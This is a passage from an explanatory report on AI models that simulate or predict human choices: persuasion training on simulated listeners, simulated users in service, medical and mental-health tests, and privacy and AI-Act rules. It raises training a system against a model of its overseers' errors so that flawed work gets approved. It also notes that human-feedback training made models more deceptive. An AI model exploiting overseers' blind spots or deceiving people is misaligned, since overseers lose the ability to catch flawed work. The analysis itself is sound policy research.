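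A small model trained with these turn-by-turn rewards won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without them and 25.8% for the best ready-made model. The small model also did well against listener models that were not used in its training.

All these simulated listeners, though, followed rules that the researchers had written. One rule makes a listener permanently resistant to any strategy that the persuader repeats more than twice without progress. The rule has some basis in psychology, but the researchers chose the threshold. A persuader that has learned to change strategy after two attempts may therefore have learned a tactic that works only on the simulated listeners.

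### Listeners that give in to a repeated sentence

The value of such practice depends on whether simulated listeners change their minds for the same reasons as people. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of listener. The first was an ordinary language model instructed to play a person with a given starting belief. The second also received a description of how that person's beliefs were connected.

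The third kept its beliefs outside the language model, in a small network of probabilities. A network for the claim that social media are making people stupid might include the belief that short videos reduce attention span. When the persuader writes a message, a language model splits it into points and estimates which beliefs each point relates to. A fixed formula then raises or lowers those probabilities, depending partly on whether this listener responds more to logic, emotion or authority. The language model then writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

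In one test, the persuader only repeated a sentence stating that the claim was true, or one stating that it was false. This moved both language-model listeners further than real arguments from GPT-5 did, by 0.076 and 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 1. It moved the structured listener 0.069 less than the arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, the repeated sentence moved the ordinary listener's belief by 0.89, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than 0.01 from the same starting point.

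The choice of simulated listener affected which persuader looked strongest. Moore and colleagues ranked the sentence-repeater against five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. It came second with the ordinary language-model listener, first with the one given the description of connected beliefs, and last with the structured listener. Gemini 3.1 Pro also looked much less persuasive with the structured listener than with the other two. A company that used the wrong listener to choose or train its persuader could end up with one that only repeats itself.

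The structured listener is more plausible, but the evidence that it resembles people is weaker than these results suggest. All the human participants talked to GPT-5, so nobody measured how people respond to the repeated sentence. The scores for human-likeness reflect the judgment of another language model. It gave the structured listener's conversations 81 out of 100, about the same as the 80 it gave real ones, and gave the other two listeners' conversations about 64.

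A more direct test used data from 76 people who had discussed the same claim. The researchers gave each simulated listener a real participant's starting beliefs and compared its final beliefs with those of other participants who had started with similar beliefs. The three simulators did about equally well on this measure, with an average error of 0.143 for the structured listener and 0.145 for each of the other two. Predicting one participant from another gave an error of 0.151. Moore and colleagues treat the result only as a pilot and leave it to future work to test whether persuaders that train on a simulator also do better with people.

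### Fitting a listener to court verdicts

Another approach is to fit the listener to decisions that people actually made. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, who built the Old Bailey games that Wei and colleagues later used, also fitted a model of judgement to 56,623 cases from 446 court sessions. The model comes from economics and describes how far people depart from correct reasoning about probability. For a choice between guilty and not guilty, it says that

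new odds of guilt = (strength of the evidence)<sup>β</sup> × (earlier odds of guilt)<sup>α</sup>

where the strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the defendant were guilty. Correct reasoning sets α and β to 1. If the earlier odds are even and the evidence is four times as likely under guilt, the new odds are 4:1, a probability of 80%. A court that underreacts, with β = 0.5, reaches only 2:1, or 67%. One that overreacts, with β = 1.5, reaches 8:1, or 89%. The researchers estimated α, β and the probability needed for a conviction separately for each session.

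They then gave these numbers to seven language models and asked them to decide the cases in ten randomly chosen sessions. For comparison, the same models were given a verbal description of a judge with similar tendencies. Compared with the description, the numbers improved agreement with the real verdicts by 4.7 to 9.1 percentage points for five models. Claude Sonnet 4 gained the most, rising from 71.1% to 80.2%. Agreement fell by about two points for two Llama models.

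These gains are modest, and the best result with a description (79.6%, from Llama 3.3 70B) was almost as good as the best result with the numbers. The researchers seem to have estimated the numbers from the same sessions they used in the test, which would mean the results measure how well the models imitate known verdicts, not how well they predict new ones. The comparison also leaves out the baseline of always giving the most common verdict. A single language model extracted both the verdict and the strength of the evidence from the trial records, so the outcome may have affected its ratings of the evidence.

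Cheng and colleagues also used their simulated listeners to train persuaders. One group of persuaders practised only on listeners told to reason correctly, and another practised on a mixture with various biases. Both groups were then tested on simulated listeners with values of α and β from the 446 sessions. For a small Llama model, the average change in belief was 0.257 after practice on correct reasoners and 0.440 after practice on the mixture. For a small Qwen model, the figures were 0.204 and 0.344, while a Mistral model did slightly worse after practice on the mixture. Training on varied listeners seems to help some persuaders, at least with other simulated listeners.

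### Simulated customers and patients

Researchers who test assistants have compared simulated users with people much more directly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a standard test of customer-service agents in which a customer wants, for instance, to change a flight or return an order. In the study, 451 people played the customer in 165 tasks, and then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

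Most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it was. They were too cooperative and volunteered details that a real customer would give only when asked. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. When the agent made a mistake, people complained, while simulated customers often tried another approach without protest.

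More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and neither were models that other researchers had trained to play users. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues described the known differences between simulators and people to one simulator and told it to behave more like a person. Some of its habits improved, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

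*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Replacing one simulator with another changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points, as much as an improvement to the agent might. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white Americans who spoke standard English, but only 39.4% for black Americans who spoke African American English. Among people over 55, the gap was nearly 19 points. Results with simulated users were closer to those for the white Americans, so a company that tested only in simulation could easily miss how badly its agent served the black Americans.

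In medicine, the gap was wider. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name relevant conditions and choose the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had help from one of three chatbots. The chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they were given the full description directly. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than people who mostly used search engines.

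| What the researchers measured | Result with simulated users | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues: service tasks completed | Up to 77.8% | 63.6% |
| Seshadri and colleagues: retail tasks that always failed in simulation | 0% | 30.8% |
| Seshadri and colleagues: retail tasks that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation | 60% | 39.0% |
| Bean and colleagues: relevant condition named | 60.7% | Under 34.5% |
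| Bean and colleagues: right level of care chosen | 57.3% | Under 44.2% |

Chance probably explains part of the difference in the second row. Seshadri and colleagues ran each task only five times to measure its difficulty, and a task with a true success rate of 20% would fail in all five runs about a third of the time. Across all difficulty levels, success averaged 50% in simulation, by design, and 45.2% with Americans, a much smaller difference.

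Bean and colleagues' simulated patients did better than real people, and the scenarios in which they named the right condition did not predict those in which real people did. Their results also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. When the researchers read 30 of the real conversations, they found that 16 people had left important information out of their first message. People also failed to pick out correct suggestions when the chatbot made them. The chatbots were from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a simulated patient with the whole case in its prompt is a poor test of whether they do.

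The most favourable evidence comes from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which used 909 conversations between people and chatbots about mathematics homework and document writing. Simulators that received a profile of the user's background and writing style rated the assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.7. This is consistent with the other results, because a simulator that is too easy on every assistant will overstate how well each one works but can still rank them roughly correctly. A developer choosing between two versions may need only the ranking, but a hospital deciding whether to offer the assistant to patients needs to know how often it will succeed.

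### Simulated users in crisis

Researchers cannot ethically let a chatbot encourage a real person's delusions to see what happens, so simulation matters most in tests with vulnerable users. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced an early test with 16 cases of 12 turns each. Later tests use simulated users that react to the chatbot. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), for example, simulates 30 invented people in 16-turn conversations, with and without delusions, and varies how their distress develops.

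In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis, mania and depression, with six aims, such as seeking agreement with a false belief or becoming dependent on the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to provoke unsafe replies, played each user in conversations with nine chatbots, 810 in all. An automated judge scored the chatbots from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

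The chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania, and they tended to get worse as a conversation went on. Grok 4 had the highest (worst) average score and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest, at 1.02. Claude was still the safest when an OpenAI model played the users and did the judging, though its score rose to 1.9. The researchers also replaced the first seriously worrying reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were slightly less worrying for at least five turns, by an average of 0.41 points. A developer could apply this by having a monitor correct the first bad reply.

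Most of the evidence that these simulated users are realistic comes from clinicians' impressions. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, 27 clinicians rated the conversations 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average and called only 1% of the exchanges clearly artificial. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) reports ratings of simulated patients with alcohol problems, who scored 3.93 for matching their diagnosis and description but 3.47 for whether someone could mistake them for real patients.

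*VERA-MH* (2026), which describes another test of this kind, warns against relying on such ratings. Clinicians know how patients talk in therapy, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot, and nobody has established what a realistic conversation should look like. Simulated patients may also follow stereotypes of an illness, which could make them seem more convincing to an expert. *SimAI* (2026) tested three chatbots with 42 simulated users at risk of psychosis and found failures similar to those psychologists had found by playing such users themselves. This comparison is better evidence than an impression of realism, but the psychologists were also imitating users. *DelusionEval* (2026) reviewed several earlier tests of how chatbots respond to delusions and found that none drew on real conversations between users and chatbots.

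Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a minimum estimate of the risk. This is reasonable for the kinds of failure that can occur, since real users will behave in ways the 30 profiles do not cover. But the results may overstate how often failures occur, because the simulated users were trying to cause them and most real users are not.

The researchers are releasing their simulation software and data so that others can test new chatbots. A company that wanted lonely users to depend on its companion app could also use the software to train the app, by rewarding the replies that the judge scores worst for encouraging dependence.

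### When a wrong simulation matters most

Better simulation would help both testers and persuaders. A simulated customer who forgets the order number and loses patience would expose weaknesses in a service agent, and a sales agent would learn from practicing on the same simulation how to keep such a customer on the line. Poor simulation misleads both testers and persuaders, as the tests with polite customers and the success of the repeated sentence show, although the two depend on accuracy in different ways.

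A tester looking for failures needs only some of the simulated conversations to be realistic. If a chatbot encourages a simulated user to stop taking their medication, anyone can read the conversation and judge whether a real person might have written the user's messages. It doesn't matter how common such people are or whether the simulator predicts anyone's next message. Variety among simulated users helps the tester more than accuracy about the average user. A persuader needs a simulator that reacts as real people typically do, because its profit depends on how often they agree.

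This advantage disappears when the tester wants to show that an assistant is safe. If 1,000 simulated conversations produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%, but only for users who behave like the simulated ones. If the assistant fails only when people leave out a symptom, and simulated patients never do, running more simulated conversations will not reveal the problem.

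A simulator's mistakes also do more damage in training than in testing. An ordinary test doesn't change the assistant, so the assistant encounters the simulator's weaknesses only by chance. Training reinforces whatever earns a reward, including trivial arguments and false evidence that happen to work on the simulator. A developer that trains its assistant on the same simulated users until it passes the test has the same problem.

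Poor simulators give the public only limited protection from persuaders. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on a crude simulated person kept most of its effect on real people, although only in a simple game. A commercial persuader can also correct its mistakes with live feedback. Suppose a simulator reduces 1,000 possible sales messages to a shortlist of ten, and the company tries these on real customers. The company needs about 15,000 customers per message, or 150,000 for all ten, to tell a message that sells to 11% of customers from one that sells to 10%. A large shop could run this test in days. The simulator only has to put a good message on the shortlist, and a message that fails loses the company only a few sales.

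Training a persuader on live feedback would mainly replace the lies that work only on simulators with whatever works on people, and would not make the persuader honest. Wei and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training on human feedback made language models more deceptive.

Testers can learn from real conversations too, but harm to a user is usually rarer than a sale, takes longer to appear and often happens where the company can't see it. Testers also can't deliberately give worse replies to people in crisis to measure the difference. For ordinary customer service, Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely in simulation, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to check whether the conclusions hold. *SimAI* proposes a similar check against real conversations for vulnerable users, but only where ethically feasible. Until someone carries out that check, tests with simulated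 vulnerable users can provide much more convincing evidence that a chatbot is dangerous than that it is safe.

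## Rules for building, holding and using these models

Software that simulates customers can help a dishonest sales agent or test an honest one, so a law against building it would stop both uses. A law against misuse would allow the software, but someone would have to detect the misuse. Governments can also act earlier by limiting who may collect data about people or download a finished model. Most current law that applies to choice predictors covers the data or the use, while rules for the models themselves depend largely on voluntary commitments.

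### Personal data and inferred traits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. It defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to analyse or predict such things as someone's preferences, behaviour, health or performance at work, a definition that closely fits models that predict individual choices. Profiling is legal if the organisation has one of six grounds, of which consent is the best known. Another is "legitimate interests", which lets a company process data without asking if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned. Direct marketing can qualify, but anyone profiled for it has an absolute right to object, and the company must then stop.

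The organisation must also specify its purpose when it collects the data, and it can't later switch to an incompatible one. A pharmacy that keeps prescription records to prevent dangerous drug combinations could not simply reuse those records to predict which customers will pay more. Scientific research has an exception, so a university may be able to reuse data that an advertiser could not.

Consent to one use of data may not cover another. Bonagiri and colleagues point out that Diego, their invented patient, might agree to let his clinic use his records without realising that the clinic will simulate his reactions to different treatments.

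Traits a model infers are harder to control than data people hand over. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish seven states of information, including collected, inferred and acted upon, and argue that traditional data governance covers only the first. The EU's highest court has extended some protection to inferences. It ruled in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam are the candidate's personal data, and in 2022 that the extra protection for sensitive subjects, such as health and politics, also covers information that reveals them indirectly. One of Chiron's tests is to infer which mental-health condition the author of a series of tweets has. A company that made this inference about someone in the EU would usually need that person's explicit consent. But impulsiveness, loneliness and low self-esteem are not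 on the list of sensitive subjects, and they may be more useful to a seller.

People can correct a wrong address more easily than a wrong prediction. If a model predicts a 70% chance that a customer will accept an offer and the customer refuses, the customer can't use that one refusal to show that the figure was wrong, because about three in ten such customers would refuse even if it was right.

Data rights protect people even less from steering that needs no profile of them. Li and Yin, for instance, fitted their behaviour models to one group's decisions and then used the models to change other people's decisions. The group whose decisions were modelled could consent to the use of its data, but the people being steered had no data in the models to control.

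These rules may also become looser. A November 2025 package from the European Commission would amend the GDPR to cut companies' compliance costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and a bankruptcy court there is deciding what happens to private chats from more than 21 million American Character.AI accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Character.AI let people chat with invented characters, including "therapists" and "physicians". After going bankrupt, the company put its platform and these chat histories up for auction. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), some users told the characters about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders. The sale also includes the profile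 and IP address behind each conversation, and a risk score for every user the company had flagged.

Someone could build digital twins from such records, since building one takes only a person's history and a language model. No bidder has announced a plan to do this, and a conversation with a fictional character may reveal less than a research interview. But the sale shows that private conversations can pass to an owner the users did not choose.

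The first bidder was Smirks and Pangs, a company formed one day before Character.AI selected its $10 million offer. The New York investment firm Octave Advisors backs it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. The contract required a court order allowing the chats to move without anyone's further consent, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Character.AI's privacy assurances would expire when the sale closed, and the buyer gave none for afterwards. The states had earlier set nine conditions for a sale, but Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the draft contract.

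On 23 November 2026, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the proposed sale. The terms would free the buyer from Character.AI's privacy policy, let it refuse when users asked it to erase their data, and allow it to sell the data on. The policy had told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

Under American bankruptcy law, a company whose privacy policy forbids transferring personal information can sell it only if the sale is consistent with the policy, or if a court approves the sale after an independent ombudsman has examined it. The court must also find no evidence that the sale would break other laws, so the states' claim that the sale violates state law could block it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), North Carolina's attorney general said the court had ordered a privacy ombudsman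 to review any sale of user data.

Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. The company denies that it is selling to a data buyer. It says user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts and chats, but that the accounts of users under 18 will not move. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

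Leaving minors' accounts out of the sale meets only part of the states' demands. In a filing quoted by Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, the states also object to selling chats that users wrote as minors and chats with sensitive content. The buyer would apparently still get the teenage conversations of users who have since turned 18.

The winning bid comes to less than $2 for each remaining American account, and that price includes the brand, the apps and the AI models. Park and colleagues paid their participants $60 each. To model people on a large scale, buying a failed company could be far cheaper than recruiting participants.

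Users who want to keep their chats have a good reason to want the transfer, but the buyer can run their accounts without being allowed to profile them for other purposes. The court could approve the transfer only to run the accounts, require the buyer to honour deletion requests, and bind any later owner to the same limits.

### Rules for the model itself

Even if a buyer of Character.AI deleted every chat, the company's models could still contain information learned from those chats. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the court should pause the sale of both the chats and the models until it knows how the company built the models. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI* describes a complaint that accuses the company of "retroactively repurposing user data" to fine-tune its language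 model. There is a precedent for deleting models too. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built from users' photos without proper consent.

Chiron's training data raises a similar problem. One of the sources Ye and colleagues list is myPersonality, a Facebook app that offered personality tests from 2007 to 2012 and invited users to share their data for academic research. Those users could hardly have expected their answers to help train a model that anyone can download and use to profile strangers.

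The EU's AI Act sets special duties for providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Centaur's fine-tuning took about five days on one chip, or at most about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, which is less than 1/20,000 of the threshold. Llama 3.1 70B, the model it was built on, is also below the threshold. Computing power is a poor guide to how useful a model is for steering people, because a small model that specialises in predicting them may be more useful for this than a large general one.

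In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice that developers of models above the threshold can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who follow it must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. This covers strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. An overseer who approves a powerful AI system's actions could plausibly belong to the second group.

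Leading developers disagree about whether to treat manipulation as one of the gravest risks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, which still include biological, chemical and cyber risks. It planned to rely instead on rules for its models' behaviour, investigations of misuse and restrictions on political campaigning. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm.

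Anthropic's framework for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has focused on weapons and automated AI research. The company covers manipulation mainly in its usage policy, which binds customers, and in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Under the constitution, Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses.

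These commitments fit a chatbot that argues with someone better than they fit a predictor that returns a number. A prediction that message A has a 62% chance of success doesn't deceive anybody. To stop misuse, the company hosting the model would have to notice what a customer was doing with thousands of such predictions. Hosted models also seem to refuse few requests for predictions about individuals. Ye and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol on 4,767 cases, some of which asked for the author's mental-health condition, and it refused 60.

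### Open weights or restricted access

Anyone can download Centaur and Chiron and run them without a host that could notice misuse. Ye and colleagues state that Chiron is only for scientific research and rule out unauthorised profiling, covert surveillance and high-stakes automated decisions in hiring, credit, insurance and diagnosis. But they can't see what users do with downloaded copies or take those copies back.

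Open weights have already helped outsiders find faults in Centaur. Some discovered its superhuman memory, and others measured how little it improved predictions of programmers' answers. The second test needed the probability that the model gave to each answer, which companies that host chatbots often don't provide. Customers who want to check a vendor's claim of 90% accuracy can't run such tests on a private model. An organisation can also run an open model on its own computers instead of sending its employees' or patients' records to an AI company.

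Restricting access lets the developer vet users, keep logs and close accounts. This protects people from outsiders, but not from the developer or from a platform that has both a predictor and its users' data. Restricting access to Centaur would also have achieved little, because its training data is public and Oh and Gobet matched its performance on familiar experiments with much smaller models. Chiron gives a manipulator only a modest advantage over commercial models on unfamiliar questionnaires.

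The case for restricting a model is stronger when it is hard to reproduce and directly useful for steering people's choices. One example is the reward model that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used to make open models more persuasive. Few people could collect the tens of thousands of conversations it learned from, so publishing its weights would give others an ability they could not easily get otherwise. A model that predicts the mistakes of a particular team of overseers is an even clearer case, since hardly anyone outside the organisation has a good reason to use it.

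Openness would let researchers publish general predictors and leave regulators to concentrate on data and use. Under restriction, researchers would publish results but give only approved colleagues access to the models, so other scientists would have to accept findings they could not fully check. Researchers could also withdraw a restricted model if a participant revoked consent or a court ruled against it, which no one can do once thousands of copies exist. On present evidence, openness seems better for general predictors such as Centaur, and restriction for persuasion reward models and models of named people.

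### The European ban on manipulation

The AI Act's ban on manipulative AI has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission adopted guidelines on it two days later, though they are not binding, as Radel-Cormann (2025), in *Prohibited AI practices*, notes. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a practice is illegal only if it meets four conditions:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
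2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A seller who uses a predictor to pick the clearest of ten messages doesn't meet the second condition. If the predictor picks a misleading message about an expensive loan, the seller may meet all four. DLA Piper (2025) reports that under the draft guidelines, no human has to intend the deception. This matters for choice predictors because a search for the most effective message can select a misleading one without anyone asking for it.

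A second ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Like the first, it requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require deception. Freshfields gives the example of insurance pricing that exploits lower-income customers' economic situation to charge them more. The ban would not cover a predictor that finds impulsive or grieving customers unless their condition amounted to a disability, so traits that the GDPR does not treat as sensitive may also be unprotected here.

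Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the distortion is prohibited only if it goes beyond "lawful persuasion", which broadly means influence that is open about its aims and leaves people able to judge for themselves. The Commission also expects compliance with the GDPR to reduce the risk of manipulation.

The hardest condition to prove may be that people would have decided differently. If 62% of shoppers buy after a misleading message and 48% would have bought after an honest one, at least 14 of every 62 buyers, or 23%, bought because of the misleading message. Nobody can tell which buyers these were, but a regulator could use the seller's tests to show the effect on the group. The regulator would need a right to see the seller's records, and the seller would need to have kept them.

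Significant harm is easier to show for a ruinous loan than for a changed opinion. Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot moved answers on an economic policy by one percentage point. A shift of that size could decide a close election, yet no voter would have lost money or become ill. Significant harm is also hard to show when financial losses are small, although the Act's preamble allows for harm that accumulates over time.

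The European Parliament approved amendments to the EU AI Act in June 2026. According to *AI Act* (European Parliament, 2026), they simplify compliance while keeping the law's main provisions. They also ban "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties for many high-risk systems, including those used in employment, will now start on 2 December 2027. Companies that break one of the Act's bans already risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

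### A proposal to regulate models of a person

Bonagiri and colleagues think that these laws often apply too late. Diego's therapist might read his objections to a treatment as a symptom that the model predicted. The model's output would then have affected Diego's care without any automated decision or any action by the model. They want rules that apply as soon as someone relies on a model's output about a person's mind.

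They assess each digital twin under five headings. The table pairs these with most of the requirements they propose for high-risk cases.

| Heading | What it covers | Related requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What the twin may do or agree to on the person's behalf | Separate permission for modelling, simulation, action and sharing; technical barriers to other uses |
| Autonomy | Whether it starts actions or simulations without a request | Labels on messages and commitments that it produces; human confirmation when the stakes are high |
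| Access and control | Who can inspect, correct, share or switch off the twin | A procedure for disputing its claims; retirement of outdated or unwanted twins |
| Accountability | Who answers for harm | Logs of data, versions, approvals and uses; independent review |
| Availability | Who can benefit from a twin and who can refuse one | Access to important benefits; freedom to refuse without losing work or care; limits on institutions that run many powerful twins |

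Developers would also have to test whether a twin measures what they claim. For example, a model may correctly predict that a patient will miss appointments, but the clinic may label the problem "low motivation" when the patient has no reliable transport. That mistake could lead to the wrong treatment.

Bonagiri and colleagues would classify a twin as high-risk in fields such as healthcare, employment and political persuasion, or whenever an institution used it on someone without meaningful consent. They also want the rules to apply whenever a twin's user has the power to intervene in someone's life, however accurate the model is. That fits the evidence that weak predictions can still be profitable.

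Existing law, however, covers more than their argument suggests. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's estimate of whether someone will repay a loan can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a choice predictor whose forecasts an insurer or employer routinely follows.

Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. A digital twin may consist of a person's history pasted into a chatbot's prompt and exist for only a few seconds, so an inspector would find no separate model to register or retire. People who build shadow twins in secret are also the least likely to ask permission or keep accurate logs. The requirements should work better for clinics, insurers and large employers, which regulators can identify and inspect. They would do little about models of a typical person, since the rules Bonagiri and colleagues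 propose cover such models only when someone applies them as if they described a specific individual.

Strict rules could also make research much more expensive. Mills cites a European Commission estimate that complying with the AI Act costs an extra €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. If each of the 1,052 twins in Park and colleagues' study counted as a separate system, compliance would cost about €25 million to €43 million. A workable rule would have to assess the method once, not every twin. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments only delayed the problem.

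The AI Act exempts systems whose sole purpose is scientific research. Bonagiri and colleagues' high-risk category has no such exemption, and it includes any twin that an institution uses about someone else, so it covers nearly every academic study. But they ask for independent review in proportion to the risk. For volunteers who have given informed consent and whose twins only answer survey questions, an ordinary ethics committee should usually be enough. The requirement to retire a twin on request would be a greater obstacle, because it conflicts with publishing the weights of a model trained on participants' data.

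### One predictor in three hands

Suppose three users in the EU download the same choice predictor. An advertiser uses it to choose messages for customers. An employer uses it to predict which staff will perform badly. A team that checks an AI system's overseers uses it to predict which flaws each code reviewer will miss, so that it can send risky code to someone else.

| Rule | Advertiser | Employer | Checking team |
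|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR rules on profiling | Apply; customers can object and stop it | Apply | Apply |
| AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation | Apply if the use distorts decisions and is likely to cause significant harm | Rarely relevant | Rarely relevant |
| AI Act's high-risk duties | Usually none | From December 2027 | From December 2027, if the reviewers are workers |
| Bonagiri and colleagues' proposal | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |

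The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is to evaluate workers' performance or to allocate tasks according to individual behaviour or traits. A system that assigns code to reviewers based on the mistakes each one tends to make fits this description. The team trying to make AI safer will therefore have more duties than the advertiser, including telling workers and their representatives before it starts. The difference is reasonable because an employee can't easily leave a job to avoid being profiled, while a customer can ignore an advertisement. For the same reason, regulators seldom accept employees' consent as freely given, so both the employer and the checking team would usually need another legal ground.

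The law distinguishes these two uses mainly by their consequences. If a manager relies on the predictor's score to dismiss someone, the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions may apply even though the manager signs the dismissal letter. Asking a second person to read some code has no comparable effect on the first reviewer. But the same records could serve both purposes, and a company might declare both when it starts collecting them.

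Judging code reviewers' careers by their records of missed flaws would be unfair, though tempting, because a record good enough for assigning second checks may be far too weak for that purpose. Suppose two equally good reviewers each miss 25% of flaws on average, and their company tests each of them on 20 planted flaws. Their results will differ by two or more flaws nearly 60% of the time. Wrongly sending one reviewer's code for a second check because of that difference wastes an hour of someone's time, but a manager who uses it to decide whom to dismiss is choosing almost at random.

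Reviewers have other reasons to object to such a profile. It records what they overlook and perhaps when they are tired, which would interest a saboteur or a future employer, and it may go out of date as they gain experience. Reviewers could reasonably ask to see and dispute their results, to keep them from the managers who decide pay, and to have old ones deleted. The team can still keep secret which flaws it has planted.

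The team could avoid much of the problem by modelling reviewers as a group. It would record which planted flaws most reviewers miss and add checks for those, without keeping individual scores. In a large team, the pooled figures would not identify anyone, though in a team of three they might. The group model would find the shared mistakes that majority votes can't correct, but it couldn't match each piece of code to the reviewer best suited to it. A company could start with the group model and keep individual records only if a trial showed that using them helped reviewers catch substantially more flaws.

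The law does less to restrict the use that matters most for oversight, which is training a system against a model of its overseers' errors. The AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on those systems, but neither the Act nor the GDPR specifically forbids such training. A developer could tell its reviewers about their profiles, store the profiles securely and delete them on time, and still use them to train a system that gets flawed work approved.
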